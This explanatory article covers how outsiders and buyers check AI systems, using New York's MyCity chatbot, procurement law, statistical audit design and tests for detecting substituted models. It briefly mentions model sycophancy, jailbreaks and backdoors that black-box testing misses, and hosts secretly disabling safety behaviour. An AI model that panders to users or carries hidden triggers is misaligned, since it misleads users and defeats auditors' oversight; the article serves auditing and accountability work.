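# Third-party and procurement-based assurance of AI systems

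## Who checks an AI system, and why buyers and outsiders are asked to

Third-party and procurement-based assurance of AI systems means having people who did not build a system check it. They may work for independent bodies, such as auditors, evaluators and certifiers, or for organisations that buy AI, which check systems through purchasing rules, contracts and their own tests. Most organisations that use AI did not build it, and as of early 2024, developers mostly evaluated their proprietary systems in-house and disclosed their methods and results selectively, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

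New York City's MyCity chatbot illustrates how the roles divide. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation launched it in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The agency had planned to build the wider MyCity web portal with its own staff but found that it had too few and hired about 50 outside vendors, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Microsoft powered the chatbot through its Azure AI services. A company spokesperson said Microsoft was working with city employees to ground the answers in official documents, according to Fortune's *New York City AI chatbot telling businesses to break law* (2024). The city thus assembled the chatbot from a large company's technology, contractors' work and its own documents, rather than buying a finished product. The foundations alone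 reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

In a chain like this, the developer builds the model, the vendor sells a product that contains it (sometimes they are the same firm), and the buyer purchases and uses the product. They have access to very different information. The developer of a language model holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, along with the training data and the results of internal tests. The New York agency had the documents behind the bot, a record of users' questions and weekly reports on the answers. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two newsrooms that tested the bot in 2024, could only type in questions and read the answers.

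Testing through the text box alone revealed serious errors. According to the bot's answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which is illegal in the city. The bot also could not state the minimum wage correctly. Auditors from the office of the Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, later asked it about disposing of business rubbish. It replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. The agency rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations for MyCity. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then called the bot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

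### Parties, audits and access

Developers or vendors carry out first-party checks on their own systems, customers carry out second-party checks, and bodies independent of both carry out third-party checks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of a third party: anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That would include a colleague from another department, as well as the New York Comptroller, who belongs to the same city government as the buyer but answers separately to the voters. The stricter definition, which requires independence from both seller and customer, is more useful for judging a check because readers mostly want to know whether the checker gains or loses by the result.

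Assurance means gathering and judging evidence so that someone else can justifiably rely on a claim about a system. An audit is a narrower, structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Kim and colleagues borrow the distinction from business accounting, where an audit verifies a company's statements and assurance also covers the processes that produced them. For AI, they draw three distinctions. Audits examine outcomes, while assurance also examines how people built the system. Audits mostly come after deployment, while assurance can run from the first idea onwards. Audits establish what is wrong, often under legal compulsion, while assurance is supposed to help the team fix it. They treat an audit as one large component of assurance. Other writers use "audit" for the whole process, so a document labelled an audit may report either kind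 of work.

The tests a checker can run depend on its access to the model. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, a checker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the checker examine the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access covers the range between the two, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. One form close to white-box, called "de facto white-box" access, lets the checker run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters.

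Outside-the-box access is separate from that scale and covers the information around a model, such as documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. An auditor could have extensive material of this kind without ever querying the system, or could query the system without seeing any of the material. The quality of this access also varies widely, since a short public summary of a model and its full training records both count.

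In New York, the reporters had black-box access. The Comptroller's auditors had that and some outside-the-box material, including the weekly reports and a one-page summary of a 2023 test. Neither group looked inside the model, which limited what they could conclude. The auditors could show that the bot answered one question in two ways, but could not explain why. Agency officials attributed this to the nature of generative AI. The agency was also still changing the data behind the bot, which could also have caused the inconsistency.

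To judge a check, readers need to know what access the checker had, who paid, what the checker found, and whether anything changed as a result. The newsrooms paid for their own tests and the city paid for the Comptroller's, so none of the money came from a company with a product to defend. Independent funding like this is less common than one might hope.

### Where a check can enter a purchase

Procurement is the formal process by which an organisation, especially a government, specifies, selects, contracts for and monitors what it buys. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) sets out the usual picture of a US city purchase, in which staff identify a use for AI, publish a request for proposals, score the bids and negotiate a contract with the winner. Some cities then put the contract to a public council meeting. The legal scholar David Rubenstein has worked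 through the federal equivalent in most detail. His *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) proposed reforms for every stage from planning to performance, and a later essay in The Regulatory Review, *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022), summarises the main ones.

The first chance to scrutinize an AI purchase comes when the buyer decides what it needs. Rubenstein wants the law to require an AI-specific risk assessment at this point, before the agency approaches the market. He accepts that this would slow purchases, but says the delay is partly the purpose because it allows deliberation that would otherwise come too late or never. The record from this stage was thin for New York City's MyCity project. A consultant had advised the city that an existing commercial product would save time and money, but the city decided to build instead. When the Comptroller's auditors asked for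 the analysis behind that decision, the agency said it had done the analysis but never produced it.

The next step is the tender, the published invitation to bid. In it, the buyer can turn the risks it has identified into questions about how an auditor would trace the system's workings from end to end, whether the vendor can explain the system's outputs, and how the vendor has dealt with discrimination. Federal agencies must judge bids solely on the criteria named in the tender, so an agency that forgot to ask about bias cannot mark a bidder down for it.

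During evaluation, the buyer can compare vendors' answers and, if the vendors agree, try the systems on its own cases. Rubenstein also suggests conditions that a company must meet before it can do business with the government. One is consent to an independent third-party audit. Another is a waiver of trade-secrecy claims for settings, such as adjudication, where officials owe people an explanation.

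The contract has to include anything the buyer wants to be able to do after purchase, such as testing the system, seeing its logs or ending the deal. This is hard with commercial off-the-shelf products, because the government gets only limited rights to data and may give up its chance to examine the product more closely, both at purchase and later. A customised system can suit the agency's needs better, but the vendor's engineers may then make choices that the law reserves for public officials.

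Monitoring lasts for as long as the system is in use, and it depends on someone enforcing the contract. New York paid one MyCity contractor $2.5 million under contracts that called for project plans, a roadmap and cost estimates. The Comptroller's auditors asked for these over many months and saw no evidence that the contractor had delivered them. The agency replied that it had never expected a final project plan or roadmap from the contractor. Procurement officers have handled paperwork disputes like this for decades, so this one is a bad sign for the enforcement of clauses about model accuracy.

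Some AI systems don't go through most of these stages. Johnson and colleagues mention donated software, purchases small enough to make with a government payment card, and features that vendors add under existing contracts.

### The argument for third parties

The case for having outsiders check AI systems depends on all four of these claims: developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own systems, outsiders can be free of that conflict, outsiders can get enough access to judge well, and their findings have consequences. Even an independent auditor is no use if they can't examine the system or if nobody acts on their report.

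In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the conflict of interest as companies "grading their own homework", which they say has a poor track record in other industries. They are concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. This conflict can distort results without anyone lying, as the figures from the New York agency, a buyer grading its own service, show. The agency reported that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate, but the Comptroller's auditors found that it had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. When measured against questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 per cent. Over July and August, 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer, or 71 per cent, gave it a thumbs down. As a share of the roughly 2,200 questions that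 users asked, the same 50 come to a little over 2 per cent, close to the figure the agency preferred. All these numbers come from real data, but a reader who saw only the agency's could not have known that it had chosen which total to divide by.

Brundage and colleagues think that developers would not fully solve this problem by publishing more. Many of the details that matter for safety and security are legitimately confidential, and the rest often take an expert to interpret. The proposed model is therefore the financial auditor, who reads private records and publishes a conclusion that others can use.

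To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues ask for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. They report that developers who grant deeper access usually do so through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so the paper is partly a case for more of their own kind of work.

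Optimists about access point out that companies already open their books to financial auditors and prospective purchasers, and their networks to penetration testers, who break in by invitation to find weaknesses. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors work with a model's internals with little risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But they also define four levels of audit by how much confidence each can support, and say the top two are not yet feasible. Some companies have also resisted deeper access. Google, lobbying over the European Union's draft AI law in 2021, maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code,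 such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

The claim about consequences may be the weakest of the four. Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits implicitly aim to hold organisations to account but rarely do. The New York case could support or weaken the claim. The reporters' findings in 2024 led to disclaimers, some better answers and a seemingly narrower range of questions that the chatbot would take. The Comptroller's recommendations were refused. The chatbot ended because of a budget gap, after a member of the new mayor's transition team who had seen the newsrooms' reporting suggested it as a possible saving. The outside check did have an effect, but it took almost two years and a change of mayor.

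One objection to outside checks is that the developer knows the system best. Its engineers have the training data, the failed experiments and the internal test results, and they can examine each part of the system and fix the problems they find. An outsider has limited time and only the access the contract allows. Models also change after the outsider leaves, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. On this view, money and attention would do more good inside the company, and an outside audit may even do harm if readers mistake a shallow review for a thorough one.

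The people who know most about an AI system also have the most to lose from a bad result, so their knowledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest. But an outsider without the developer's cooperation knows far less about the system, so the value of an outside check depends almost entirely on how much of the developer's knowledge outsiders can get and who sets the terms.

### The argument for buyers

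Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, criticize government buyers for leaving policy decisions to vendors. They begin with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear at trial. Wisconsin courts used it in sentencing, where gender may not be a factor. A defendant named Loomis challenged that use all the way to the state's Supreme Court, but the courts could never establish how the program took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about how the program should treat gender, and as far as they could tell, the vendor had decided.

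Mulligan and Bamberger argue that some choices in designing an AI system are policy decisions, such as whether it should err towards false alarms or misses, what it should predict and from which data. An agency accepts those decisions when it buys the system. But public purchasing rules exist to promote goals such as good prices, competition and fairness between bidders, and for the most part only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase in court. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want agencies to give up the "procurement mindset" and adopt these systems as they would adopt a policy, with expert reasons on the record and a chance for the public to take part. In *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*, Rubenstein agrees with much of this diagnosis but thinks purchasing law itself can address these problems, calling it a "checkpoint and catalyst" for ethical uses of AI in government.

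The hopeful version of the argument is that buyers have bargaining power, can act before legislators do, know the setting in which the system will be used, and are free to refuse it or get rid of it.

A buyer's bargaining power comes from the size of its budget and from competition among sellers. Rubenstein reasons that if an agency compares bidders on risk, vendors will compete to appear less risky. Ben Dor and Coglianese's *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021) suggests that companies adapting to government standards could inspire better practice throughout the industry. The US Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that the department's conditions for contractors can become de facto rules well outside the military.

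Buyers can also move fast. On 30 March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to write certification standards for AI vendors. The order lacks the force of law and leaves existing contracts alone, but it affects vendors anywhere in the country that want the state's business. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), describes it as an attempt to use purchasing power to "shape market behavior". Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that companies can do little about it, because they have no committee in which to soften the text and a 120-day deadline leaves hardly any time for a lawsuit. Mulligan and Bamberger would recognise the drawback, which is that purchasing is quick partly because it avoids the public procedures that slow regulation, and some of those procedures exist for good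 reasons.

Buyers also know the setting where a system will be used. A developer tests a general-purpose model on general questions, while a city knows its own minimum wage and a hospital knows what happened to its own patients. In principle, only the buyer can say whether a system works in its own setting, for the people there, but buyers may not have considered what "works" means. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how they would measure success.

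Buyers can refuse or terminate a system, as New York did when it switched off its chatbot. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk to national security, after the company had refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that the military reportedly went on using Claude in operations in Iran, so it seems that even the Defense Department could not simply stop. The episode also shows that buyers can use their leverage against restrictions on an AI system's use as well as in favor of them. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, describes regulation by contract as flexible "yet profoundly inadequate".

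The best objection to relying on buyers to check AI systems is that most are very unlike the Pentagon and often lack the expertise, bargaining power or time. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how public agencies often turn to vendors because they lack technical staff, which also leaves them unable to evaluate what they are buying or negotiate with a large firm. The firm can also invoke trade secrets. A United Nations working group reported in 2025 that procurers have "little space and time" to examine vendors' claims critically, a finding that Sanchez-Graells calls unsurprising in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*. Even at the Pentagon, according to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, retirements, buyouts and cuts are depleting the purchasing workforce just as a new AI strategy calls for it to use more discretion.

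Ready-made contract language has not filled the gap. The European Union's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, include an article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that leaves the substance to two annexes. Sanchez-Graells found one annex blank and the other nearly blank.

Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar based in Britain, has a deeper objection to the theory of buyers as gatekeepers. Orla Lynskey summarised it in a 2024 review for Jotwell. A purchasing office normally works on behalf of the department that wants the system. As a gatekeeper it must restrain that department, often from inside the same organisation and with little help from procurement law. The theory also assumes that the buyer makes the rules and the vendor follows them. But official principles such as fairness and safety are too general to put straight into a contract, so someone has to translate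 them into technical requirements, and usually only the vendor can. It will use industry standards where they exist and otherwise its own preferences. Sanchez-Graells adds that the vendor then has the advantage in the self-assessments that follow, which returns the check to the first party. He would give the task to an independent regulator with power to authorise or block AI systems in the public sector.

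That remedy is itself a third party, and third parties in turn rely on buyers. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to write audit requirements into their purchases because auditors cannot compel a developer to give them access. Buyers have at least some of that power but often lack the expertise to use it. An arrangement in which the buyer requires access and an outsider conducts the audit looks promising, but purchases may not work that way in practice. Cusenza (2025), in *From Policy to Practice*, remarks that scholars and policymakers widely agree on the promise of procurement but largely overlook whether the contracts deliver it. Hospitals, city governments, federal agencies, employers in New York and the frontier developers have all tried some version of outside or buyer-led checking, and their experience tests each of these premises.

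## What can be tested through an interface, without seeing inside the system

Many buyers have only black-box access to an AI system, like the reporters who tested New York's chatbot. For example, an imaginary city housing office pays a software company for a tool to screen applications for rent assistance. The tool reads an application and answers "approve" or "refuse". The vendor says it uses a particular open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download), which a separate hosting company runs on its own servers. The office can't see those servers or the vendor's code. It wants to know whether the tool treats different groups of applicants alike, how often it makes serious mistakes, and whether it uses the model named in the contract.

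### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues list the testing methods that each kind of access allows, with more access allowing more methods. With queries alone, the office can run test sets, which are fixed collections of cases, and its staff can try by hand to make the tool misbehave. It can also run automated attacks, which search for inputs that make a system fail. Some attacks vary an input many times and keep whatever works, while others reuse inputs that made a different model fail.

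| What the checker has | Methods this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Test sets, attacks by hand, automated attacks that rely on outputs or on another model |
| Queries and the probabilities of possible next words (one form of grey-box) | All of the above, and attacks guided by those probabilities |
| The ability to run any process on the model, but not to copy it (de facto white-box) | All of the above, and attacks guided by gradients, attacks on the model's activations, study of its internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
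| The model itself (white-box) | All of the above, and copying the model's parameters |
| Information around the model (outside-the-box) | Review of development methods, training data and source code, and tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own testing |

A checker who has only the documents in the last row can't even run a test set, so documents can't replace queries.

Suppose the tool refuses every application that mentions domestic violence. The refusals might come from the language model, from a filter that screens text before the model reads it, or from another that screens the answer. Staff could reword the applications to find out which phrases trigger refusals, but any of these components could be reacting to them. Casper and colleagues point out that a checker who can only send queries can't study such filters separately from the rest of the system. The repair depends on which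 component is at fault. The vendor can change a faulty filter, but if the fault is in the model, the main remedy that query results offer is further training on the cases that went wrong, which can leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones.

Asking the tool to explain its decisions wouldn't help much, because the reasons language models give tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased.

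Rare failures are even harder to test for, because testers can't try every possible input and have to guess which ones are worth sending. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger). Some of the inputs that white-box methods find are gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

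The best example from Casper and colleagues is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. A checker who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it didn't pander to conservatives or liberals, but can't be sure that the next one will be similar. With access to the model's activations, the checker could look for any trace of the user's politics in them. Finding none would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading activations are imperfect, so part of the advantage of white-box access is still unproven. Ordinary buyers seldom get to look inside a model, although some outside evaluators of frontier models negotiate deeper access.

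### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Auditors need the trained model to see how a particular system behaves. The training data, the training procedure, or the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and the way its components connect, without the learned weights) is not enough, because developers can produce many different models from the same data or architecture, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness.

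An auditor who has only documents can question a system's design but may not be able to tell what effects it has, as Facebook's news feed shows. Around 2017, the company's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. Its data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, but the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the procedure might have made Facebook justify the choice or drop it. That seems right, but an auditor with only the formula could have asked about the weights without being able to say how they changed anyone's feed.

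Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car. The auditor can try situations that haven't happened yet and reuse the same test after the developer changes the architecture, while the developer reveals few trade secrets. The auditor can also easily repeat a test. To run a comparable test on a human hiring department, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved and have them judge the same applications repeatedly, and they could easily behave better than usual while the auditor was there.

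This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, because Cen and Alur accept that queries are often not enough. Queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers differ more over how much further access an auditor should ask for. Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because a test that has to work across many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the scrutiny a system deserves. For the housing office, the answer depends on the claim it wants to check. Queries are the natural way to measure approval rates, which are facts about outputs, but the reason for a refusal is not a fact about outputs.

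To decide how much evidence is enough, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to give up a starting assumption. The office first writes its requirement as a quantity that must not exceed zero. If it will tolerate a gap of 5 percentage points between the approval rates of groups A and B, the quantity is:

g = |approval rate of A − approval rate of B| − 0.05

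The tool complies when g ≤ 0. Before collecting evidence, the office chooses a starting assumption, states where its test cases come from, and sets the false-positive rate, which is how often it is willing to fail a tool that complies.

A buyer can write into its contract a presumption that the tool complies or that it does not. Under a presumption of compliance, the buyer has to prove any breach, and the vendor has no incentive to supply data that might help. A presumption of non-compliance moves the burden of proof to the vendor, which then has a strong reason to cooperate.

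### How many queries the office needs

Say the office sends in 200 applications from each group and the tool approves about half of each. Chance alone moves the measured rates around. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

The standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points. If the office measures a gap of 6 points, the true gap could be zero or as large as 16 points.

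Power is the probability that a test detects a problem that really exists. With 200 applications per group, the office has a power of only about 17 per cent against a true gap of 5 points, so it would miss the gap about five times in six. For a power of 80 per cent, it needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 applications per group

The choice of presumption has a large effect at these sample sizes. Suppose the contract allows a gap of 5 points, the office accepts a 5 per cent false-positive rate, and the smaller test measures a gap of exactly zero. If the office presumes compliance, the tool passes easily, since only a measured gap of more than about 13 points would prove a breach. If it presumes non-compliance, the tool fails, because a true gap of 8 points is still plausible. With 1,570 applications per group, the tool would pass even under this stricter rule if the measured gap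 were no more than about 2 points. As Cen and Alur stress, a test can give statistically significant grounds for rejecting the starting assumption but never for confirming it, so a vendor that advertises "no significant difference" may only have run a small test.

The office can measure the gap more precisely with the same 200 applications by sending each one twice, changing only a detail that indicates the applicant's group. Most of the variation between applicants then cancels out. If the answer changes in 10 per cent of the pairs, the margin of error on the gap falls to about 4 points. This design measures only the effect of the changed detail, so it would miss a gap that arises because, for example, the tool penalises irregular income, which is more common in one group.

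Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the office ran a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate every month on a compliant tool, using fresh cases each time, it would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Cen and Alur list repeated audits, and audits against several criteria at once, among the problems that a single hypothesis test doesn't solve.

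Serious mistakes need a different calculation, because the office hopes to find none. Suppose it runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 in 1,000. The office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the tool fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses, which allows for up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the office has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure in its test but should still expect about 100 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

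Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use and that the system doesn't change. An office that tests with neatly typed applications learns little about how the tool handles handwritten ones, and the vendor may replace the model the week after the test. The trials also have to be independent. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 applications provides far less information than testing 3,000 different ones. Testers also have to be able to recognise a failure, and for many decisions they need cases whose correct outcome the office already knows.

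Counting failures ignores near misses, which also carry information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a particular bad output, even if it usually doesn't. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the paper can extend the trend from a small test to a much larger deployment. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but an error of that size could mean 1,000 failures instead of 100. A buyer who sees only text would also have to send each query many times to estimate the probability of a bad output.

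The trend breaks down if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test cases lack. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried such forecasts on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each prompt's score was the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models tested, the forecast was lower than the highest score that occurred. The paper's remedy is to train models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, which the housing office can't do through a text box.

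### Whether the office gets the model it pays for

So far the office has tested whatever model answers its queries, which may not be the one in the contract. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* why a hosting company might substitute another model. Large models are expensive to run, and the host can save money by using a smaller one or by quantizing the contracted model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. The host might also send requests to another model at busy times without intending to cheat anyone.

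Some evidence suggests that customers do not always get what they expect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 commercial endpoints (connections to a particular model at a particular provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had published. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any changes that would affect the output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited provider whose endpoints passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

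The obvious checks don't work well. The office could download the model, ask it and the provider's service the same questions, and compare the answers word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions, using a setting that always picks the most likely next word, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies. They attribute the differences to small variations in how graphics processors compute and in the software each provider uses. Comparing benchmark scores can fail to reveal a different model, because different models can get nearly the same score. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, a quantized version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8 per cent and the original 78.2.

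Statistical tests compare many answers at once. Gao and colleagues collect answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted reference, then measure how similar the answers are, character by character, within each collection and between the two. If answers are less similar between the collections than within them, the collections probably come from different models. To judge how large a difference chance could produce, they can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the collections and measure again each time.

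Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use a reference copy differently. For each of 100 prompts, they collect one answer from the provider and 100 answers from their own copy of the model. They then use their copy to score how predictable each answer is. At every step, a language model ranks all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, which is zero if every token is the model's top choice and rises as the tokens become less likely.

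The test then ranks the provider's answer among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37. When the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is like one more draw from the reference copy and is equally likely to land anywhere. Over 100 prompts, the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If another model wrote the answers, the positions tend to bunch up. The test flags a mismatch when the spread is so uneven that the same model would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time.

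Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power, meaning how often it detected a substitution, and averaged it over every level of substitution, from no requests to all of them. For three small models quantized to 4 bits per weight, average power ranged from 0.39 to 0.64. For 8-bit versions, which are closer to the originals, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.13, so the test flagged them little more often than it would raise a false alarm. Average power was much higher, between 0.86 and 0.90, when the provider had secretly added instructions that switch off a model's safety behaviour. When they ran the unchanged models on a different type of graphics processor, the test raised an alarm in 6 to 9 per cent of trials, slightly more than the intended 5 per cent.

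Small technical differences can also cause false alarms. Gao and colleagues' method flagged one provider's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the method flagged the copy in only 21 per cent of trials. Zhu and colleagues' own test was much less sensitive to the missing space.

### Honest providers also differ

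Honest providers also differ in ways that affect the words themselves, which are harder to fix than a missing space. They choose a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. They may also penalise repeated words, cut off unlikely tokens, or add a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the customer never sees. They often don't document these choices. Zhu and colleagues assume that the auditor can match the provider's settings, and they count it as an advantage that their test also detects settings that differ from the declared ones. The housing office may not care about a slightly higher temperature as long as it gets the right model, so before testing it has to decide which differences would break the contract.

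Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies address this in *API-TAIL* (2026) by testing against a range of honest set-ups. An API is the connection through which software sends queries to a model, and the "tail" is the small group of answers that look most out of place.

The method starts by measuring how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. Adding these up gives a total for the answer, which the auditor compares with the total the model would expect for its own writing:

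z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then looks for the single temperature that centres the whole batch's z scores on zero. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, and this adjustment removes most of that shift. A substitute model still produces individual answers that are surprising at any temperature. Finally, the auditor counts the answers with a z score above 3.

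In theory, 200 honest answers should contain fewer than one such score on average, but real settings produce more. To set a fair threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95 per cent of honest audits would not exceed, and they used the highest of these counts.

They tested the method on 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two open-weight models. They assumed, reasonably, that these endpoints were honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. For the substitution trials, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. The table gives the results for one main substitute per claimed model: the previous Qwen release, and a cheaper Gemma model that uses only part of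 its network for each token. "Short" answers had at most 30 tokens and "long" answers at most 400.

| Claimed model and answer length | Alarm if more than this many of 200 answers stand out | Highest false-alarm rate | Power at 10% substitution, 200 requests | Power at 10% substitution, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
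| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

If a host sends 10 per cent of requests to a substitute, 200 requests yield about 20 substituted answers. On short Qwen answers, the test raises an alarm only if at least eight of the 200 stand out. When the substitute is the previous release of the same model, its answers are so similar that often fewer than eight do. At 5 per cent substitution there are only about 10 substituted answers, and the test's power falls to 9 per cent.

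Less closely related substitutes are easier to catch. Across all 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length, the median power at 10 per cent substitution and 200 requests was 99 per cent. The worst result was for long answers from the previous Qwen release, as hosted by its own developer. The test detected this substitute at most 7 per cent of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of 400 answers. At that level, the test had a power of 100 per cent against another provider's version of the same release, also with long answers. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test that catches a substitute at one provider will catch it at another.

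The older methods lose power when they have to allow for honest variation. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the rank-based test and Gao and colleagues' test against the same honest configurations, both had zero power on short answers at 10 per cent substitution and 200 requests. Mei and colleagues used their own adaptations of the rival methods, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the direction of the result makes sense because a threshold loose enough to accept every honest configuration will also accept some substitutes.

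The auditor also has to calibrate the test on the configurations that honest hosts use. Mei and colleagues had found in earlier work that the Qwen developer's own endpoint penalises repetition. When they left such penalties out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate for that endpoint rose to 27 per cent. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. An alarm therefore means that the answers don't match any configuration the auditor chose to allow, and the host may have an innocent explanation.

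An audit with this method costs less than 16 cents in query charges and takes between two and eight minutes of a graphics processor's time. The main obstacle for the housing office is that its tool answers with a single word, while these tests need running text from the model without the vendor's added instructions. The office would have to ask for a direct connection to the hosted model, and should do so before it signs the contract. It may also struggle to plan the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that existing methods fix the number of queries in advance, so an auditor can't tell how many a given error rate will require or whether a reasonable budget could detect substitution in a small share of responses.

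### Closed models and resellers

Buyers of closed models such as GPT-5 can't download a reference copy, but they can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. They can also use fingerprinting, which means sending chosen questions and matching the answers to a library of answers from known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used both methods on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, including in regions where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers and tested three in depth, with eight models at each.

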